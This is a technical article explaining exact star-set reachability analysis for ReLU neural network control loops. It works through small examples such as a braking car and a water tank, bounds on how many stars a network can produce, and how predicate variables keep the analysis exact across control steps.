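# Exponential growth of star sets in exact reachability analysis of ReLU control loops

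## Feedback loops, reachable sets and star sets

In a neural network control system, a neural network steers a physical process through a feedback loop. The network takes measurements of the process as input, outputs an action, and then receives the measurements that result. Reachability analysis computes all the states that the process can enter from a given set of starting states. If none of them is dangerous, this proves that the system is safe. The computation can be exact for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and processes that obey linear equations in discrete time. The reachable states at each step then form a finite union of convex polytopes (shapes with flat faces and no dents), and each polytope is commonly represented as a star set, or star. A ReLU can split one star into two, later ReLUs can split both parts again, and the loop returns to the same network at every step,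 so the number of stars can grow exponentially.

### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant and the device that steers it the controller. At control step k the plant is in a state x(k), a list of numbers such as a distance and a speed. The controller receives the plant's output y(k) = C x(k), where the matrix C selects or combines the quantities that the sensors measure. It computes an input u(k) = F(y(k)), with F standing for the whole network, and the plant moves to

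x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k).

The matrix A describes how the plant moves without input, and B describes how the input changes that motion. The next control step starts from the new state.

*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) analyses a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle ahead. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle and the car's velocity v. The controller receives both, so C is the identity matrix. One control step lasts 1/15 of a second, in which the distance shrinks by v/15 and the velocity changes by u/15, where u is the acceleration. A therefore has the rows (1, −1/15) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1/15). If the car is 97 m from the obstacle at 25.5 m/s and its acceleration is −6 m/s², one step later it is 95.3 m away at 25.1 m/s. Two networks together form F. The first, with ReLU layers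 of 50 and 30 neurons, was trained by reinforcement learning to choose a brake force. The second, with 80 neurons, converts brake force and velocity into an acceleration.

Each ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums them, adds a constant, and applies max(0, z) to the result z. This replaces a negative z with zero and leaves a positive z unchanged. Every other operation in the loop, in both the network and the plant, is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, so the only nonlinearity in the analysis is the kink in max(0, z) at zero.

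### Reachable sets and safety

The reachable set X(k) contains every state that the loop can be in at step k, starting anywhere in the initial set X(0). In one experiment with the braking car, X(0) covered distances from 97 to 97.5 m and velocities from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. Each later set follows from the one before:

X(k+1) = { A x + B F(C x) : x in X(k) }.

The same x appears twice on the right-hand side because each state receives only the input that the controller computes for that state. Simulation follows one x at a time. It can expose an unsafe run, but even this small rectangle contains infinitely many starting states, so simulation cannot test them all.

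Safety over a bounded number of steps can now be tested geometrically. For a chosen last step k_max and set of unsafe states, the loop is safe up to k_max if and only if none of the sets X(0), …, X(k_max) intersects the unsafe set. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, applied this test to an adaptive cruise controller, which must keep its car behind the one in front by at least 10 m plus the distance its car covers in 1.4 s. A single linear inequality describes the states that break this rule, so the unsafe set is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The test covered the five seconds after the leading car brakes suddenly, or 50 control steps of 0.1 s each.

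The guarantee holds only up to step k_max, so the choice of k_max needs a justification. For the braking car, Tran and colleagues chose a horizon at least as long as the car would need to stop under full braking, which is roughly v/12.5 seconds from a speed of v m/s. At 25 m/s that is two seconds, or 30 control steps.

### Exact and over-approximate verdicts

An exact analysis computes X(k). Its verdict is "safe" if X(k) misses the unsafe set at every step and "unsafe" if the two overlap at some step, because the loop can reach every state in the overlap. An over-approximate analysis computes a set that contains X(k) and may also contain unreachable states. If this set misses the unsafe set at every step, so does X(k), which proves the loop safe. If it overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states, so the verdict is "unknown".

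The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard terms for the difference between exact and over-approximate analysis. A method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Exact analysis is both sound and complete, while over-approximate analysis is only sound.

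NNV (Neural Network Verification), an open-source MATLAB toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University, supports both exact and over-approximate analysis. In exact mode, it can return every initial state that leads to a violation. In over-approximate mode, as Tran and colleagues describe in their paper on the tool, NNV follows up a possible violation by running simulations from random starting points, 1,000 of them in the cruise control study. It reports "unsafe" if any of these runs is unsafe and "unknown" otherwise.

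An over-approximate analysis can use a single set per step, so it needs much less computation than an exact one. Exact analysis is easier to justify for a control loop than for a network on its own, because any unreachable states that an over-approximation adds at one step enter the controller again at the next. This surplus can grow until the computed set is useless for any proof. The exact set is also needed to measure how much of an over-approximation is surplus.

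However, NNV computes exact reachable sets only for discrete-time linear plants with piecewise-linear controllers such as ReLU networks. For a nonlinear plant, it computes an over-approximation. The safety test can also be inexact. In the braking study, the safety condition limits the inverse of the time to collision, which is not a linear function of the state. Tran and colleagues enclosed its values over each reachable set in an interval and tested the interval, so their procedure returns only "safe" or "uncertain", even when the reachable sets are exact.

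### Star sets

To carry out any of this, a program needs a way to store polytopes and push them through affine maps and ReLUs. A star set stores a polytope indirectly. It consists of a centre c, a basis matrix V whose columns v₁, …, v_m are the basis vectors, and a system of linear constraints Cα ≤ d, and it denotes the set

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }.

The weights α₁, …, α_m are the predicate variables. (In the literature, C denotes both this constraint matrix and the plant's output matrix, which are unrelated.) Every bounded convex polytope can be written as a star set. *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) gives the simplest construction, which takes the origin as the centre and the unit vectors as the basis, and keeps the original inequalities with α in place of x.

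*Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* (Duggirala and Viswanathan, 2016) illustrates the idea with a car that moves along a line at a constant acceleration of 2. The car's state is (velocity, position), and the initial set is the square in which velocity and position both lie between 2 and 4. As a star, the square has centre (3, 3), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints that keep α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. In matrix form, C has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and d is (1, 1, 1, 1).

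Two units of time later, the velocity has grown by 4 and the position by twice the old velocity plus 4. This is an affine map x ↦ Wx + b, and its effect on a star follows from multiplying out:

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The new centre is Wc + b and the new basis matrix is WV. The constraints don't change. Here the centre moves to (7, 13) and the basis vectors become (1, 2) and (0, 1), so the square becomes a slanted parallelogram.

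Suppose the analysis now needs only the part of the parallelogram with position at most 12. In general a half-space has the form Hx ≤ g, and substituting c + Vα for x gives

(HV)α ≤ g − Hc,

which is one more linear constraint on α. In the example it reads 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. The centre and the basis vectors do not change at all.

| Star | Centre | Basis vectors | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial square | (3, 3) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1 |
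| After two time units | (7, 13) | (1, 2), (0, 1) | unchanged |
| Part with position ≤ 12 | (7, 13) | (1, 2), (0, 1) | as before, plus 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1 |

The centre in the last row, with position 13, lies outside the set. This can happen because "centre" only means the point from which the basis vectors start.

Because a star stores its shape indirectly, finding even simple facts about it requires linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints and for which fast solvers exist. To find the range of one coordinate, a solver minimises and then maximises that coordinate of c + Vα subject to Cα ≤ d. For the cut parallelogram, the velocity 7 + α₁ ranges from 6 to 7 and the position 13 + 2α₁ + α₂ from 10 to 12. Ranges matter at every ReLU because a neuron whose input keeps one sign over the whole star needs no cut.

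NNV avoids solving some of these linear programs by using a quick estimate based only on the separate range of each predicate variable. In the example, α₁ lies between −1 and 0 and α₂ between −1 and 1, so the estimate puts the position between 10 and 14. The true maximum is 12, but the estimated range always contains the exact one. If the estimate rules out a change of sign, NNV does not need the exact range.

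Linear programming can also determine whether a star intersects an unsafe set. The program adds the unsafe set's inequalities to the star's constraints and checks whether any α satisfies them all. Suppose positions of 17 or more are unsafe for the uncut parallelogram. Reaching them requires 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 4, but the left side never exceeds 3, so the intersection is empty and the car is safe at that moment. If positions of 15 or more are unsafe, the requirement becomes 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2, which α = (1, 0) satisfies, giving the unsafe state (8, 15). Because affine maps leave the predicate variables unchanged, the same α in the initial star gives the starting state that leads there, (4, 3). Bak and Duggirala use this property to produce a complete trace from the initial set to the violation.

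### Stars compared with ordinary polytopes

The two standard ways to store a polytope are by its facets, as a list of linear inequalities on x, and by its vertices, as a list of corner points. *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) compares the computation each one requires. With facets, intersection means joining two lists of inequalities, but a linear map is simple only when its matrix is invertible, and otherwise takes time exponential in the dimension. With vertices, any linear map is simple because only the corners need to be mapped, but intersection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

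A ReLU network alternates between both operations, and its matrices are seldom invertible. The first layer of the braking controller maps two inputs to 50 neurons, so its weight matrix is not square. The matrix that sets a switched-off neuron's coordinate to zero is singular. Converting between facets and vertices as needed does not help much, because the two lists can differ enormously in length. A box in 50 dimensions, for example, has 100 facets and about 10¹⁵ vertices. Tran and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of NNV's older polyhedron method mainly to affine maps and these conversions. If the braking car's initial rectangle is stored as a star, multiplying it by the first weight matrix produces a star with two basis vectors of 50 entries each and leaves the four constraints unchanged.

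The star avoids the slow step by postponing it, keeping the polytope in the space of the predicate variables, where cuts are easy to compute, and storing the accumulated map separately in c and V. In exchange, the method has to solve linear programs, which grow as cuts add constraints. The evidence so far favors this trade-off. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran both exact methods on 17 verification tasks for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. The polyhedron method hit a one-hour limit on seven tasks and took 36 to 80 times as long as the star method on the other ten. However, both methods cut sets at ReLUs in the same way, so stars make each piece faster to process without reducing the number of pieces.

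Duggirala and Viswanathan first introduced stars to verify linear systems from simulations. In a linear system the effects of displacements from the centre add up, so an n-dimensional system needs only n + 1 simulations, one from the centre and one for each basis vector. Older methods could require following exponentially many corners. Bak and Duggirala extended the method to systems with outside inputs and analysed a model with more than 10,000 dimensions, about a hundred times as many as existing tools could handle. In 2019, the paper with the ACAS Xu comparison applied stars to ReLU networks, as part of NNV, and the braking study applied them to a feedback loop with a linear plant.

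NNV still uses stars, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that extends the same template of centre, basis and constraints to video, graphs and uncertain network weights. According to the tool's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), its initial analysis of a benchmark may be exact or over-approximate, depending on the network's size and the complexity of the input. Tumlin and colleagues also added a mode that samples the network and gives only probabilistic guarantees, because the computation needed for exact analysis can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, those whose input takes both signs over the set being analysed.

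## How a ReLU layer splits one star into several

A layer's weights and constants define an affine map, which turns one star into one star, so only the ReLUs can change the number of stars. A star-based analysis handles the ReLUs one neuron at a time, with an operation that Tran and colleagues call stepReLU. For a layer of 50 neurons, the analysis applies one affine map and then up to 50 stepReLU operations, each acting on every star produced by the previous one.

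### The stepReLU operation

Take a star with centre c, basis matrix V and constraints P, as it stands after the affine map. Coordinate zᵢ of its points is the input to neuron i. The operation finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that zᵢ takes over the star. What happens next depends on their signs:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs zero on the whole star. The operation multiplies c and V by a matrix M, which is the identity matrix with a zero in place of the i-th diagonal entry. This flattens the star onto zᵢ = 0.
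- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable over this star. The operation cuts the star along zᵢ = 0, keeps the half with zᵢ ≥ 0 unchanged, and flattens the other half with M.

In the unstable case the result is a union of two stars:

⟨c, V, P and zᵢ ≥ 0⟩ ∪ ⟨Mc, MV, P and zᵢ ≤ 0⟩.

Each half of a split star keeps the original predicate variables and gains one linear constraint, so a star that has passed through N neurons has at most N more constraints than the initial star. The halves share the boundary zᵢ = 0, but this overlap does not change the output set because both branches of the ReLU output zero there.

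An activation pattern is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Each star that leaves the network holds the outputs of the initial points that share one pattern. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the method as enumerating paths through the network, with one output star per path. The number of output stars equals the number of feasible patterns, which are those that at least one initial point produces.

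### Two neurons, then three

Suppose the initial set is the square with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1, and a layer has two neurons with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. After the affine map, the star has centre (0, 0) and basis vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its coefficients α₁ and α₂ are x₁ and x₂.

The input x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron is unstable and the star splits. One half gains the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. The other gains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and M changes its basis vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Over each half, x₁ − x₂ still ranges from −2 to 2, so the next stepReLU operation cuts both. The cuts follow the diagonals of the square and produce four stars:

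| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Part of the square | Output star |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right quarter | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| on | off | top quarter | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| off | on | bottom quarter | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| off | off | left quarter | point (0, 0) |

The two segments are edges of the triangle and the point is one of its corners, so the triangle equals the output set. The algorithm keeps all four stars because stepReLU never compares one star with another. Dropping the other three would also be wrong in a control loop, because the next plant state depends on both the current state and the controller's output, and the four stars come from different states.

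With a third neuron whose input is x₂ − 0.5, seven of the eight possible on/off patterns are feasible. The line x₂ = 0.5 splits three quarters of the square in two. In the bottom quarter, x₂ never exceeds 0, so the new neuron is off throughout and the quarter does not split.

Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the star. Over the full square, x₂ − 0.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, but over the bottom quarter it ranges from −1.5 to −0.5. The algorithm that Tran and colleagues published in 2019 computes the ranges once, when a star enters the layer, and reuses them for every piece of that star. It would therefore cut the bottom quarter too, and one of the resulting stars would be empty because no point satisfies its constraints. The pseudocode of Bak and colleagues avoids this by checking the sign of each neuron's input again for each piece. Empty stars don't affect exactness, but they waste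 computation until a feasibility check removes them.

### Fewer linear programs

Computing a neuron's exact range takes two linear programs, so a layer of 50 neurons requires 100 linear programs for each star that enters it, or 100,000 for 1,000 stars.

NNV avoids many linear programs by quickly estimating each neuron's input range with a sum over the separate ranges of the predicate variables. For a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ + 3 over the square, the estimate runs from 1 to 5. The input is always positive, so the neuron is on everywhere in the square and needs no linear program.

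The analysis uses linear programming only if the estimate includes both signs. The true range may still have one sign, as with x₂ − 0.5 over the bottom quarter when the estimate uses the original range of −1 to 1 for x₂. This two-stage procedure comes from work on image networks, where it saves the most time. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* that, at 0.01 seconds per linear program, finding the exact ranges for one set of size 224 × 224 × 32 would take about 10 hours.

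Sources disagree on how much computation it takes to optimise over a star. Bak and colleagues call it "slightly less efficient" than optimising over a zonotope, a simpler kind of set for which the plain sum is already exact. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as needing much more computation. Timings on image networks support the second description. In VGG19, a large image classifier, most of the analysis time went to the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which both depend on linear programs. For a controller with a few dozen neurons per layer, the analysis computes far fewer ranges per star, but it may have to do so for thousands of stars.

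### Later layers and other activation functions

The next layer processes each star separately. If the two-neuron layer has outputs y₁ and y₂, a neuron in the second layer might have the input y₁ + y₂ − 1. This input ranges from −1 to 1 over the triangle, so the triangle splits in two. Both segments also split. At the point (0, 0) the input is −1, so the neuron is off and no cut is needed. The three splits increase the number of stars from four to seven.

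In the original square, the new cut is a bent line that runs from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), down to (0.5, −0.5), and then to (0, −1), changing direction wherever it meets a diagonal. Neurons in the first layer can only cut the initial set along a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, but cuts from later layers bend at the earlier cuts and can pass through many more pieces than a flat cut can.

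Flattening a star limits how much it can split later. A single point can't split again, and a layer of N neurons can divide a segment into at most N + 1 parts. Pieces on which many neurons are off therefore tend to produce fewer descendants inside the network.

Activation functions with more than one kink can split a star into more than two. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extended the exact method to any function made of finitely many straight pieces. The hard tanh function, for example, returns its input between a lower and an upper limit, and the nearest limit otherwise. If a star extends beyond both limits, the method cuts it into three, leaves the middle part unchanged and flattens each outer part onto its limit. A function with p straight pieces can split a star into up to p stars at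 a single neuron.

Saturation is natural in a controller because brakes and motors have limits, and Tran and colleagues note in the braking study that their method extends to it directly. Three stars per neuron is again a worst case. If both neurons of the two-neuron layer used hard tanh with limits −1 and 1, the square would split into five pieces rather than nine: a central diamond and four corner triangles. The count is lower because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both fall outside these limits at any point in the square.

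### How many pieces are possible

A network with N ReLU neurons has 2ᴺ possible activation patterns, so it can never produce more than 2ᴺ stars. For most networks this bound is far too high. For a single hidden layer, a tighter bound is the maximum number of regions that N hyperplanes can form, because each neuron's input is zero on one hyperplane.

In two dimensions the hyperplanes are lines, and adding them one at a time gives a bound on the number of regions. The k-th line meets the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points. These points divide the line into at most k sections, and each section cuts one existing region in two, so the line adds at most k regions. Starting from one region, N lines give at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For three lines this is seven, the number found for the square.

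The same argument works in any dimension. A new hyperplane adds as many regions as the earlier hyperplanes form within it, and it has one dimension fewer than the space around it. If R(N, n) denotes the maximum for N hyperplanes in n dimensions, then R(N, n) = R(N − 1, n) + R(N − 1, n − 1), and the solution is

R(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j out of N items. This is the hyperplane arrangement bound. For a fixed dimension n it grows roughly like Nⁿ, which is polynomial in the number of neurons. Only when n is at least N does it equal 2ᴺ.

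The first layer of the braking controller has 50 neurons, and the initial set has two dimensions. The layer can therefore produce at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 stars, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, if every neuron split every star. The bound depends on the dimension of the set. After the first layer the stars have 50 coordinates, but their dimension is still at most two because affine maps and projections can't raise it.

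The bound can therefore be applied layer by layer. Each star that enters the second layer, which has 30 neurons, can split into at most 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 parts, so the two layers produce at most 1,276 × 466, or about 595,000, stars from one initial star. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this method and the tighter bounds that come from tracking how the geometry of the regions changes between layers. Each further layer multiplies the bound by another factor, so the bound grows exponentially with depth, although it is polynomial in the width of the layers.

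### Networks that reach exponential counts

Some networks do show this exponential growth. Consider a single input y between 0 and 1 and a layer with two neurons whose inputs are y and y − 0.5. Combine their outputs into

2 max(0, y) − 4 max(0, y − 0.5).

The result rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as y goes to 1. The neuron with input y is always stable and the other is always unstable, so the layer splits the interval into two stars, each covering the full interval from 0 to 1. If the next layer is identical, it splits both, and ten such layers produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stars from 20 neurons. In a single layer, 20 neurons could divide the interval into at most 21 parts. All 1,024 stars describe the same interval, which is an extreme case of the redundancy seen in the square.

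General results of this kind come from research on linear regions, the parts of the input space on which a network acts as a single affine map. Researchers count them to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a lower bound for a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L. With suitable weights, such a network has at least

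⌊n₁/n₀⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋ × R(n_L, n₀)

linear regions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For that shape the formula gives about 2.4 × 10¹¹ regions, and every additional layer of 50 would multiply the number by ten. A single layer with the same 300 neurons could form at most 2 × 10¹⁰.

Linear regions differ slightly from activation patterns, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) notes that the literature often conflates them. Two neighbouring patterns may give the same affine map, for instance when the neuron that separates them has no influence on the output. The exact star method still splits the set there, so it can produce more stars than there are linear regions, but not fewer.

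### Counts in random and trained networks

The weights in these constructions are carefully chosen, and ordinary networks usually produce far fewer regions. According to *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only linearly with the number of neurons, whereas in the interval example it doubled with every two neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* proves an upper bound, far below the exponential maximum, on the expected number of activation regions in deep networks at initialisation. In its experiments, the number stayed low throughout training, even when the task was to memorise data and more regions would have helped.

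These statements concern averages and typical networks, so they can't guarantee a low count for any particular controller. Exact counting is possible only on a small scale. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts, within the permitted pixel range, for networks with two hidden layers and 22 hidden neurons in total, trained on images of handwritten digits. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) replaces the full count with an estimate from sampled activation patterns, which is orders of magnitude faster when there are many regions. It also reports that stable neurons contribute less to the number of regions, as expected from the stepReLU rule.

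For reachability analysis, the relevant count is the number of patterns within the initial set, which may be a small part of the input space. For example, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars for the ACAS Xu network N2_8 on the input set of safety property φ₃. Antal and colleagues obtained 1,805 stars for the same network on the input set of property φ₄, and 3,322 when they removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed.

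Antal and colleagues list results on φ₄ for 13 networks, with star counts ranging from 542 to 13,143. Even the highest count is below 2¹⁴, the number of stars there would be if 14 of the 300 neurons split every star and the rest split none. Without the speed limit, the counts were between about 1.8 and 18 times as high, with a maximum of 95,003. In the same study, a thermostat controller with 20 hidden neurons produced 4 stars for temperatures between 22 and 23 °C with the heater on, and 14 for all temperatures up to 17 °C with the heater off.

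The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the number of stars. Tran and colleagues also analysed a digit classifier with only 140 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, but with 784 inputs. With that many inputs, the arrangement bound is no better than 2ᴺ. The exact method succeeded when each pixel could vary by up to 0.0058, but beyond that it produced too many stars and the computer ran out of memory. Most controllers have few inputs, so they are closer to ACAS Xu than to the digit classifier, at least for a single pass through the network.

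### Processing the pieces in parallel

Once a cut has separated two stars, they can be analyzed independently. NNV therefore distributes the stars entering a layer across several processor cores, and each core applies the affine map and the stepReLU operations to its share.

For the network with 421 stars, running the analysis in parallel cut the verification time from 790 seconds on one core to 80 seconds on ten, almost the ideal tenfold speedup. With 90 cores it took 31 seconds, about 25 times faster than on one core. One likely reason the speedup falls short of 90 times is that the analysis begins with a single star, so most cores are idle until it has split enough times.

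However, the cores still have to process the same 421 stars between them. More cores divide the time by a fixed factor at best, while each unstable neuron that cuts every star doubles the work. Seven such neurons would more than cancel even a perfect 90-fold speedup. The stars also have to fit into memory, as the digit classifier showed.

Memory use depends partly on the order in which stars are processed. NNV's original method completes one layer for all stars before starting the next. Bak and colleagues instead follow one star to the end of the network before returning to the others, so far fewer stars are held in memory at once. With a ten-minute limit per task, this order solved about 120 of 180 ACAS Xu tasks, compared with about 90 for the layer-by-layer order. Most of the gain came from unsafe networks, where the analysis can stop at the first violation. Both orders took a similar time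 on safe networks, because a proof of safety has to cover every feasible pattern.

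## How the pieces are carried through the control loop

The stars that leave the network describe controller outputs. To continue round the loop, the analysis has to combine each of them with the plant states that produced it. In the braking study, Tran and colleagues do this with an algorithm that keeps one list of stars per control step. The list for step 0 holds only the initial star. The algorithm builds the list for X(k+1) from the list for X(k) as follows:

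1. Create an empty list for X(k+1).
2. Take a star ⟨c, V, P⟩ from the list for X(k) and multiply its centre and basis by C, which gives a star of controller inputs.
3. Pass this star through the network with stepReLU. The result is a number L of control stars ⟨c̃ⱼ, Ṽⱼ, P̃ⱼ⟩, with j running from 1 to L.
4. For each control star, add the state star ⟨Ac + Bc̃ⱼ, AV + BṼⱼ, P̃ⱼ⟩ to the new list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other star in the list for X(k).

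As a small example, let x be the water level in a tank, in centimetres above a mark, and let the plant be x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), so that A, B and C all equal 1. The controller has a single ReLU neuron and computes u = 2 − 1.5 max(0, x). It adds 2 cm of water per step while the level is below the mark, adds less just above it, and removes water when the level is high enough. The initial level lies between −4 and 4, so the initial star has centre 0, basis vector 1 and the constraint −4 ≤ α ≤ 4.

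The neuron is unstable over this star, so the controller produces two control stars. Where α ≤ 0, the output is 2, so c̃ = 2 and Ṽ = 0, and the new state star has centre 0 + 2 = 2 and basis 1 + 0 = 1. Where α ≥ 0, the output is 2 − 1.5α, and the new state star has centre 2 and basis 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Only the first of these new state stars splits at the next step.

| Star | Comes from | Level | Range of α | Levels covered |
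|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | α | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
| 1a | 0 | 2 + α | −4 to 0 | −2 to 2 |
| 1b | 0 | 2 − 0.5α | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 2a | 1a | 4 + α | −4 to −2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2b | 1a | 1 − 0.5α | −2 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 2c | 1b | 1 + 0.25α | 0 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

The pseudocode that Tran and colleagues printed differs from the steps listed above only in that it empties the list for X(k+1) inside the loop over the stars of X(k), so processing each star deletes the previous star's results. The first control step is unaffected because X(0) is a single star. At the second step of the tank example, the program would compute 2a and 2b from star 1a, delete both, and keep only 2c. It would then report levels between 1 and 2, although a tank that starts at −4 reaches level 0. If levels below 0.5 were unsafe, the program would wrongly report that the system is safe.

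This is almost certainly an error in the printed version. The accompanying text describes a growing number of state sets, and the paper's lemma that the algorithm is exact holds only if the algorithm keeps them all. Tran and colleagues' earlier algorithm for a single network layer correctly empties the result list before the loop begins.

### Why joining the stars is exact

Exactness depends on the predicate variables. Take any state x in the star ⟨c, V, P⟩ and weights α that describe it, so that x = c + Vα. Inside the network, affine maps and flattening change the centre and the basis, and splits add constraints, but no operation replaces α. If α satisfies the constraints P̃ⱼ, the controller's output for this particular x is therefore c̃ⱼ + Ṽⱼα. The plant then moves x to

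A(c + Vα) + B(c̃ⱼ + Ṽⱼα) = (Ac + Bc̃ⱼ) + (AV + BṼⱼ)α,

which is the point with the same α in the new state star.

The new stars contain no unreachable states, because each P̃ⱼ includes all the constraints in P, and so every α it allows corresponds to a state in the old star. The new stars also include every reachable state, because every α that satisfies P satisfies at least one P̃ⱼ. So if the list for X(k) is exact, the list for X(k+1) is too, and the same holds at every later step.

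On a single piece, the controller is an affine control law, u = Kⱼy + gⱼ, where the matrix Kⱼ and vector gⱼ depend on which neurons are on. Substituting this law into the new basis gives AV + BṼⱼ = (A + BKⱼC)V. Each piece therefore evolves like a linear system, and when a piece splits, its two halves follow different control laws. In the tank example, A + BKⱼC is 1 below the mark and −0.5 above it. Star 2c stayed above the mark for two steps, so the coefficient of α in its level is (−0.5)² = 0.25.

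Shared variables also let the analysis connect several networks. In the braking controller, the second network takes as input the brake force from the first network and the car's current velocity. A brake-force star and the velocity row of the state star use the same α, so the analysis can stack their centres and basis matrices and keep the constraints of the brake-force star. The stacked star contains exactly the force-velocity pairs that occur together.

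### What happens when the link is lost

Suppose an analysis of the tank stored the initial levels and the controller outputs as two separate sets. The levels range from −4 to 4 and the outputs from −4 to 2. Without a record of which output belongs to which level, the analysis has to allow every combination, so the next level could be anything from −8 to 6. The upper end combines level 4 with output 2, but at level 4 the controller's output is −4. The error then feeds itself, because the controller receives the enlarged set at the next step:

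| Step | Exact levels | Levels from independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
| 1 | −2 to 2 | −8 to 6 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | −15 to 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | −25 to 10 |

The actual level settles towards 4/3 from every starting point, while the computed range keeps growing.

To prevent this, the analysis has to match individual points, not just whole pieces, and α does this without extra work. For starting levels between 0 and 4, the controller's outputs range from −4 to 2. Adding these two ranges gives −4 to 6, but star 1b covers only 0 to 2.

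The polyhedron method that preceded stars doesn't track which states produce which controller outputs. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, define the next state set correctly, with the same x in both terms, and describe their algorithm's result as exact. However, the algorithm first computes the controller's output set as a separate union of polytopes, and the next state set can't be computed exactly from the state set and output set alone. A year later, Tran and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, wrote that the polyhedron approach produces a conservative reachable set for this reason.

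The braking study supports this. Its polyhedron and interval analyses both had to combine brake forces and velocities without a record of which belonged together, and their results were too coarse to use after two control steps. Tran and colleagues call the problem "unsolvable" with these methods, which seems too strong for polyhedra in general. An analysis could carry the plant state through the network as extra coordinates that no weight or ReLU changes, and the final polytope would then contain matching pairs of state and output. But every affine map would have to handle those extra coordinates, and affine maps are already the slowest part of the polyhedron method.

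### Tracing pieces back to initial states

The algorithm never replaces α between control steps, so the constraints of a star at step k also describe a part of the initial set. If the initial star is ⟨c₀, V₀, P₀⟩ and a piece at step k has constraints P̃, the states in that piece come from exactly the initial states

{ c₀ + V₀α : α satisfies P̃ }.

In the tank example, α is the starting level, so the fourth column of the table of stars lists the starting levels. Star 2b, for example, contains the tanks that started between −2 and 0.

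To find every initial state that leads to a violation, the analysis adds the unsafe set's inequalities to each piece's constraints and applies the combined constraints to the initial star. Suppose a level of 1.5 or more is unsafe at step 2. In star 2a this requires 4 + α ≥ 1.5, so the unsafe starting levels run from −2.5 to −2. Star 2b adds those from −2 to −1, and star 2c adds those from 2 to 4. The unsafe starting levels are therefore −2.5 to −1 and 2 to 4, and all others are safe at that step. These ranges would be easy to misjudge from a few simulations because a safe range separates them.

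Tran and colleagues proved that, for a network on its own, the union of these restricted input stars is exactly the set of counterexamples. The same construction works at each step of a control loop, and the union over all steps up to k_max gives the complete set of unsafe initial states. An over-approximate analysis can't provide this, because a value of α that appears unsafe may describe a state that the loop never reaches.

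In *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) need only one star and one such test per step for a linear system without a neural network. With a ReLU controller, the analysis must repeat the test for every piece in the list.

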